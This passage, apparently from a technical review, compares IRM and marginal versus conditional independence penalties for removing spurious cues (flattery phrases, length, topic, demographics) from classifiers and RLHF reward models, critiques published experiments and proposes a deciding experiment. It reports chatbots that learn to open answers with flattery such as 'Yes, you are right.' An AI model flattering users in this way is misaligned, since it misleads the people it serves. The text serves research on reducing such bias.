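*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) complicates the idea that causal direction must determine the method. It tests invariant risk minimization (IRM), which requires training data from several environments where the unwanted association differs in strength, but no label for Z.

Suppose a shortcut agrees with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in another. The score that minimizes the cross-entropy loss for a text with the shortcut is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, in the first environment and log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, in the second, so no single score is best in both. A feature that agrees with the label 80% of the time in each environment has the same best score, 1.39, in both. The IRM penalty measures, separately for each environment, how quickly the loss would change if all the scores were scaled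 slightly up or down. It stays positive for the shortcut and can be zero for the stable feature. Roughly, IRM requires the label to be independent of the environment once the score is known, which resembles the calibration criterion in fairness research.

Grunenwald and colleagues tested each of three tasks with three sources of association. They treat predicting whether a book review is helpful and sorting news articles by topic as text-first, and predicting a film's genre from its plot description as label-first. The news classification is debatable, because a journalist usually has a topic before writing. The first source of association was a word that depended on the label, such as "moon" or "sun", inserted throughout the text. The other two were a hidden variable and a filter. At test time they reversed the association. The table shows accuracy on the reversed data, first without a penalty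 and then with IRM.

| Source of the association | Review helpfulness | News topic | Film genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label produces the shortcut | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Filter | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM was better in all nine cases, though it scored 2 to 12 points lower on data like the training set. Grunenwald and colleagues conclude that IRM's success depends less on where the shortcut came from than on whether the training environments show that the shortcut is unstable.

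This does not refute the matching rule, because they compared IRM only with ordinary training, not with a matching or mismatched penalty on Z. The gains under a hidden common cause are also less secure than they appear in the table. In the search they used to set the penalty weight, which averaged over several strengths of association, ordinary training beat every IRM setting in all twelve comparisons with a hidden common cause. They also varied how closely the shortcut tracked the hidden variable, whereas Theorem 4.2 covers changes in how common that variable is. They warn that such changes can alter the best predictor.

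In label-first data, IRM needs the same label shares in every environment, and Grunenwald and colleagues kept the labels balanced. Putting preference pairs in random order balances the labels, which makes IRM more plausible for reward models than for most label-first classifiers. IRM also needs environments where length predicts the verdict to different degrees but everything relevant to quality predicts it equally well in all of them. This second condition is harder to meet. Preference datasets differ in how often the longer response wins, but they also differ in their judges and prompts.

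A developer who can measure Z and knows how it became associated with the label may do better. Kaur and colleagues tested IRM on images of digits in which the label determined the color. Ordinary training reached 30.9% accuracy, IRM 50.0%, and the MMD penalty that matched the causal graph 70.4%, where 75% was the highest possible. The MMD penalty had an advantage because it used the color of every image, while IRM used only the environment each image came from.

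Removing the influence of an irrelevant attribute can lower overall accuracy when the attribute carries real meaning. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted "Morgan Freeman" mostly into positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly into negative ones. A misleading name lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 18.6 points. A strong IRM penalty cut this drop to 4.9 points, but accuracy across all test conditions fell from 73.9% to 70.4%. With a penalty one-tenth as strong, the drop was 14.6 points and overall accuracy was 74.5%. The model had probably learned associations with the names in pretraining, and a language model also learns a good deal about length before it sees any preference data.

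## Tests on reward models

The only published comparison of the two penalties on reward models appears to be by Wang and colleagues, who ran four experiments, each with a different irrelevant attribute. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, an open language model from Meta, and trained reward models from it with no penalty, the marginal penalty, or the conditional penalty, computing the last separately for chosen and rejected responses. They then used each reward model to train a chatbot with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Nearly all their measurements are of the chatbot, not the reward. These measurements test invariance only indirectly, because a chatbot's behavior also depends on how it behaved before reinforcement learning and on how strongly PPO optimizes the reward.

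### A flattering phrase

In the flattery experiment, Z was whether a response opened with "Yes, you are right." Each prompt contained a question and the user's hesitant but always correct guess at the answer. Wang and colleagues put the phrase before the chosen response with 80% probability and before the rejected one with 20% probability. The dataset had only 1,727 examples, so they added HH-RLHF for the initial fine-tuning.

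They sampled 50 responses for each test prompt and measured the share of prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase. Averaged over three PPO runs, this share was 92.67% with no penalty, 62.64% with the marginal penalty and 19.78% with the conditional penalty.

The gap is large, but one response without the phrase is enough to remove a prompt from the count. If every response from a given chatbot had the same chance of containing the phrase, the three results would correspond to chances of about 99.8%, 99.1% and 96.8%, so all three chatbots would flatter almost all the time. The published figures would also fit if the chatbot trained with the conditional penalty always flattered on a fifth of the prompts and rarely on the others.

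It is also unclear what a perfect result would look like. An invariant reward gives a response the same score with or without the phrase, so reinforcement learning should leave the phrase about as common as it was before. If the fine-tuned model used the phrase in 80% of its responses, independently each time, all 50 responses to a prompt would contain it for about one prompt in 70,000. Wang and colleagues remark that this model produced the phrase by default, but they do not report how often. We therefore cannot tell whether the conditional penalty kept the phrase from becoming more common or made the reward model give lower scores to responses that contain it.

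### Length in judged data

The length experiment used preference data from AlpacaFarm, a framework for studying human feedback in which people, or language models simulating them, compare finished responses. Wang and colleagues trained reward models with the conditional penalty, one for each combination of three bin counts and five penalty weights. They then ran PPO with each reward model at four strengths of the penalty for drifting from the original model, producing 60 chatbots. The 56 baseline chatbots used reward models without the independence penalty, but most of their PPO runs subtracted an amount proportional to response length from the reward, a common and simple remedy for long answers.

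They scored each chatbot against the fine-tuned model it started from, with the formula

50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / comparisons.

They call this score a win rate, but a chatbot that wins 60 of 100 comparisons and loses 40 scores 70. When they plotted the scores against length, the smoothed curves for both penalties lay above the baseline's. The best combinations of high score and short output also came from the penalized models. They give no numbers that would show which penalty did better.

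This experiment also includes their only direct examination of the rewards. They sampled 50 responses to each prompt, ranked them by reward, and computed the average length at each rank. Reward models with larger penalty weights ranked shorter responses higher. Wang and colleagues regard this as a reduction in length bias, which is plausible because the unpenalized model favored long responses. But if length is unrelated to quality among the responses to one prompt, the average length should be the same at every rank. If increasing the weight keeps moving short responses up, it will eventually create a bias toward short responses.

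### Reviews with a misleading topic

The third experiment used the review pairs described earlier, from Yelp (restaurants), IMDB (films) and Amazon (shoes). Z was whether the review mentions a certain topic. Wang and colleagues filtered each dataset so that every positive review was linked to one topic, which can lead a model to answer "positive" whenever the topic comes up.

The bias measure is positive if the chatbot leans toward "positive" when the topic is present and negative if it leans the other way. For each dataset, the following table shows the absolute value of this bias, averaged over the three topics, and the average accuracy on reviews that mention the topic.

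| Reviews | Bias: no penalty | Bias: marginal | Bias: conditional | Accuracy: no penalty | Accuracy: marginal | Accuracy: conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 70.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| IMDB | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% |
| Amazon | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 67.0% | 65.3% | 82.4% |

The conditional penalty gave a smaller bias than the marginal penalty for eight of the nine topics. For the ninth, shoe size, the bias was 2.37 points with the conditional penalty and 1.58 with the marginal one. On IMDB, accuracy was 14 to 16 points lower with the conditional penalty than with no penalty, depending on whether the review mentioned the topic, and was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A chatbot that guesses has no bias toward either answer, so some of the reduction in bias on IMDB may come from the loss of accuracy.

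The penalty weight may explain part of this loss. Wang and colleagues used a conditional weight of 0.3 on IMDB and 0.1 on the other two datasets, and in the classifier tests a conditional penalty that was too large also made a model useless. They describe a trade-off in which the conditional penalty removes more bias and the marginal penalty preserves more accuracy, and they leave its causes to future work. The table shows this trade-off on IMDB but not on Amazon, where the conditional penalty did better on both bias and accuracy.

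The unpenalized chatbots are a weak point of the comparison. Judging whether a Yelp review is positive is an easy task for a model of this size, so an accuracy of 70% suggests that something besides the topic shortcut went wrong. On shoe reviews that did not mention style, the unpenalized chatbot and the one trained with the marginal penalty were both correct only 38.30% of the time. If reinforcement learning was unstable, a penalty might have helped by stabilizing it.

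### Decisions about people

The fourth experiment used the HH-RLHF examples that contain demographic terms, in the 60 groups described earlier. Wang and colleagues measured discrimination with Anthropic's test set of yes-or-no questions about 70 kinds of decision, such as whether a patient should get priority for a kidney transplant. The explicit version fills the same template with different ages, races and genders, which gives 9,450 questions. The implicit version states the age and uses a name that suggests a race and gender.

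A statistical model then estimates how strongly each demographic attribute affects the decision, and lower coefficients mean less discrimination.

| | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, average | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Implicit, gender | 0.227 | 0.181 | 0.070 | 0.264 |
| Implicit, race | 0.251 | 0.230 | 0.213 | 0.181 |
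| Implicit, age | 0.523 | 0.261 | 0.036 | 0.060 |
| Overall average | 0.171 | 0.121 | 0.058 | 0.084 |

The marginal penalty did best overall, but its entire advantage comes from implicit gender, where the conditional penalty did worse than no penalty. For race and age, both penalties average about 0.12. The published averages also seem to contain a small error. The three implicit coefficients for the conditional penalty average 0.168, not the 0.158 that Wang and colleagues report. Correcting this would raise its overall figure from 0.084 to 0.089 without changing the ranking.

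GPT-4o compared the general quality of each chatbot with that of the unpenalized one on 1,000 test prompts from HH-RLHF, and the penalty made little difference to quality.

### Reading the results by causal direction

Wang and colleagues do not relate these results to whether the text or the label came first. The following interpretation is an inference from the conditions derived in earlier sections.

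In the flattery data, the experimenters used the label to decide where to put the phrase, so the conditional penalty is correct whether or not the rest of the response also came after the label. Kaur and colleagues analyze the case where a stable feature determines the label and the label determines the attribute, and the conditional penalty is correct there too. In the review data, a filter on sentiment and topic created the association, which again favors the conditional penalty. The judges of HH-RLHF read finished text, and selecting examples by demographic terms does not select on the verdict, so in theory the marginal penalty is the better choice. The same reasoning applies to AlpacaFarm.

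| Experiment | Source of the association | Penalty that theory favors | Penalty with less bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Phrase inserted according to the label | Conditional | Conditional |
| Length | Verdicts on finished text | Marginal | Not reported |
| Review topic | Filter on sentiment and topic | Conditional | Conditional, for eight of nine topics |
| Discrimination | Verdicts on finished text | Marginal | Marginal |

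The results match the theory in all three experiments that allow a comparison, but this would happen by chance one time in eight if each result were equally likely to match or not. The experiments differ in attribute, task and measure, so any of these differences could explain why the better penalty changed. Wang and colleagues wanted to reduce bias, not to test causal direction, and they report no repeated runs for three of their four experiments.

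The details fit less well than the ranking does. Suppose the ideal reward in the flattery experiment is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. Of the responses with the phrase, 80% are correct, compared with 20% of those without it. The average scores of the two groups are therefore equal only if the reward also deducts 0.6 points for the phrase. A marginal penalty strong enough to produce that deduction would discourage flattery, so the chatbot should have flattered less than with the conditional penalty, but it flattered more. Either the marginal penalty was too weak to cancel the reward for the phrase, or the reward model equalized the averages in another way, for instance by distinguishing less between correct and incorrect responses. Wang and colleagues tried eight weights from 0 to 10 for both penalties but do not report which ones they chose.

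The review experiment has a similar problem. The topic is in the prompt, which both responses share, so the marginal penalty hardly detects the shortcut and should have made little difference. That was true of accuracy on the Amazon reviews, but the penalty reduced the bias for all nine topics and raised accuracy on the Yelp reviews by 28 points. It may have worked by restraining the scores in general, and if so, the conditional penalty may have worked partly that way too. The marginal penalty's weight was also five times the conditional penalty's on Yelp and ten times on IMDB and Amazon.

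For discrimination, the attribute is again in the prompt, so the marginal penalty is the weaker constraint. The theory therefore predicts an advantage for the marginal penalty only if judges treated the groups differently, and nobody has shown that they did in these examples. The matching rule also does not explain why the conditional penalty does worse on gender but better on race.

For length, both penalties beat the baseline. This would be expected if the longer response won only slightly more often than the shorter one, because the wrong independence condition then does little damage. But a small advantage for the marginal penalty would also fit the theory, so this result is a weak test of it.

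### What later papers did with the penalty

The closest thing to a replication is in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, which introduced CausalRM. The paper applies the MMD penalty of Wang and colleagues to reward models based on a different language model, Qwen2.5-7B. Its results show that the gains are not limited to Llama-3, but they cannot support either the marginal or the conditional penalty because the paper does not specify which one it used.

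One of its tests resembles the flattery experiment. The prefix "Sure, here is the response:" appeared before 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses in a version of HH-RLHF. At test time, 30% of each kind had it, so it no longer predicted the label. The table shows how often each reward model ranked the pairs correctly on test data from HH-RLHF and on four other benchmarks.

| Reward model | HH-RLHF | Other benchmarks |
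|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| MMD penalty on the prefix | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | 61.2% |

An unpenalized model trained and tested on unaltered HH-RLHF data was right 70.6% of the time, so the MMD penalty recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy lost to the prefix. The label determined the prefix, so the conditional penalty is the better choice in theory. If the paper used the marginal penalty, which matches its stated goal, the result shows that a penalty mismatched to the causal direction can still be much better than none.

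The paper tested length on mathematics problems. The MMD penalty raised accuracy from 67.9% to 69.3% on test data like the training set and from 83.0% to 83.6% on other problems, while CausalRM reached 70.1% and 85.6%. The paper also grouped only the chosen responses by length and computed the standard deviation of the groups' average rewards, which was 0.09 with the MMD penalty and 0.03 with CausalRM. Equal average rewards across lengths among chosen responses would meet only half of the label-conditional condition, which also covers rejected responses, and the paper's goal is marginal independence. A reward can satisfy one condition and fail the other, so CausalRM's low standard deviation does not show that it met the goal.

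Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, left Wang and colleagues' method out of their experiments because its code was not public. They criticize it as too restrictive because, they say, it makes the scores of chosen and rejected responses follow the same distribution. That would ruin a reward model, but the penalty compares responses with different values of the attribute Z, not chosen responses with rejected ones. A milder form of the objection is correct for the marginal penalty. When good content and Z go together, this penalty pushes together the scores of groups that differ in quality.

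Li and colleagues' own method, DIR, trains a small classifier to predict whether the winner of a pair is the longer response, using the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the winner and the loser. The reward model learns to make the classifier fail. Because the loser is always subtracted from the winner, the method conditions on the label, as a penalty on the margin does, and so suits label-first data better than text-first data. Li and colleagues do not discuss the order of text and label.

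They also found a length preference that the training data do not explain. The chosen texts in their dataset were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 and 707 tokens, including the prompt), but an ordinary reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.533 with length on a separate benchmark. DIR lowered the correlation to 0.468. Some of the remaining correlation may be legitimate if longer answers in the benchmark are better. Otherwise, the preference may come from the language model's earlier training, and no condition derived from the causal graph of the preference data would account for it.

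In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) assume that hidden variables generate the text. They use the marginal condition to define "bias-free" variables as those that are statistically independent of the irrelevant attribute, and they train the reward model on these alone. They prove that the bias-free variables can be recovered if the others respond sufficiently to changes in the attribute. Neither the definition nor the theorem refers to the preference label or how it was collected. In label-first data, where an instruction to write a good answer also makes the answer longer, quality is associated with length. Their method would then treat quality as spurious and discard it.

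Ng and colleagues also cover the case where nobody has measured the attribute, by using several annotators. They assume that every annotator cares about all the bias-free variables and that no spurious variable influences every annotator, so the variables that all annotators share are the bias-free ones. This approach depends on who gave the labels, regardless of when they gave them. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that it fails for any spurious factor that all annotators consider, so it fails for length if every annotator prefers long answers.

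None of these papers bases its choice between the marginal and the conditional condition on whether the text or the label came first. No published study appears to have varied that order while keeping the attribute fixed.

### An experiment that would decide

Such an experiment needs two preference datasets that have the same prompts, candidate responses and irrelevant attribute but differ in whether the labels come before or after the text. A phrase is a better attribute than length because adding or deleting it leaves the rest of the response unchanged.

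School mathematics would be a convenient task because solutions can be checked for correctness. For each prompt, the experimenters would collect correct and incorrect solutions. In the text-first dataset, they would draw two solutions at random and add the phrase to each with 50% probability. Because the phrase is added at random, the prompt cannot be a common cause of phrase and content. A simulated judge would then apply the point rule from the earlier example of pairs, giving one point for a correct solution and one for the phrase.

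With this judge, 69% of winners are correct and 69% contain the phrase. To build the label-first dataset, the experimenters would pick the winning response first, then make it correct with 69% probability and, independently, add the phrase with 69% probability. For the rejected response, both probabilities would be 31%. The two datasets would differ in how correctness and the phrase are related, but correct responses would win equally often in both, and so would responses with the phrase. Neither the accuracy of the labels nor the strength of the phrase's association with winning could then explain a difference in the results.

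| Share of correct responses | Text first | Label first |
|---|---|---|
| All with the phrase | 50% | 57% |
| All without the phrase | 50% | 43% |
| Chosen, with the phrase | 64% | 69% |
| Chosen, without the phrase | 80% | 69% |

The next step would be to train reward models on each dataset with no penalty, the marginal penalty or the conditional penalty. The theory predicts which penalty will work better and the sign of the error. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, plus a bonus for the phrase, and that a strong penalty equalizes average scores.

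| | Marginal penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Text first | No bonus | Bonus of 0.16 |
| Label first | Deduction of 0.14 | No bonus |

The experimenters should also vary the penalty's weight, because the Bradley–Terry loss leads the model to reward the phrase in both datasets and a weak penalty removes only part of that reward. As the weight rises, the bonus for the phrase should shrink to zero where the penalty matches the causal direction. It should level off above zero for the conditional penalty on text-first data and fall below zero for the marginal penalty on label-first data. Comparing penalties at a single weight can mislead, since a weak marginal penalty on label-first data may leave the bonus near zero. A penalty on whole distributions may also make the model rely less on correctness, so the experimenters should measure accuracy at every weight.

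Scoring each held-out solution with and without the phrase and taking the difference would measure the bonus. The average difference shows the bias, and the spread of the differences shows whether the reward is invariant for individual responses or only on average. This test uses the reward model directly, so it requires no reinforcement learning.

Accuracy can mislead when a test adds a phrase only to the rejected responses. Li and colleagues tested their models on flattery this way, using the phrase "Yes, you are right." In one of their settings, 80% of the training pairs contained the phrase, and in 70% of those it was in the rejected response. The unpenalized model's accuracy rose from 82.3% on the unaltered test pairs to 90.7% on the altered ones, because it had learned to give lower scores to responses with the phrase. Experimenters should therefore compare a correct solution with an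 incorrect one four times, with the phrase in both, in neither, and in each one alone.

With five weights and five training runs for each combination, the design requires 100 reward models with a penalty and 10 without. This is feasible, since Wang and colleagues trained 116 chatbots for the length experiment alone. A third dataset would separate the effect of causal direction from the effect of filtering, which the classifier tests did not do. It would contain text-first pairs labeled by a judge who ignores the phrase, then filtered on phrase and verdict to create an association between the two. In theory, the conditional penalty is the better choice for this dataset, even though the text came before the label.

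A simulated judge makes the correct answer known, but it also guarantees that the data follow the assumed graph. If the predictions held, the next step would be to replace the judge with people and the random draws with a language model instructed to write good or bad solutions. Those instructions may change the solutions' style as well as their correctness, the kind of complication found in real label-first data.
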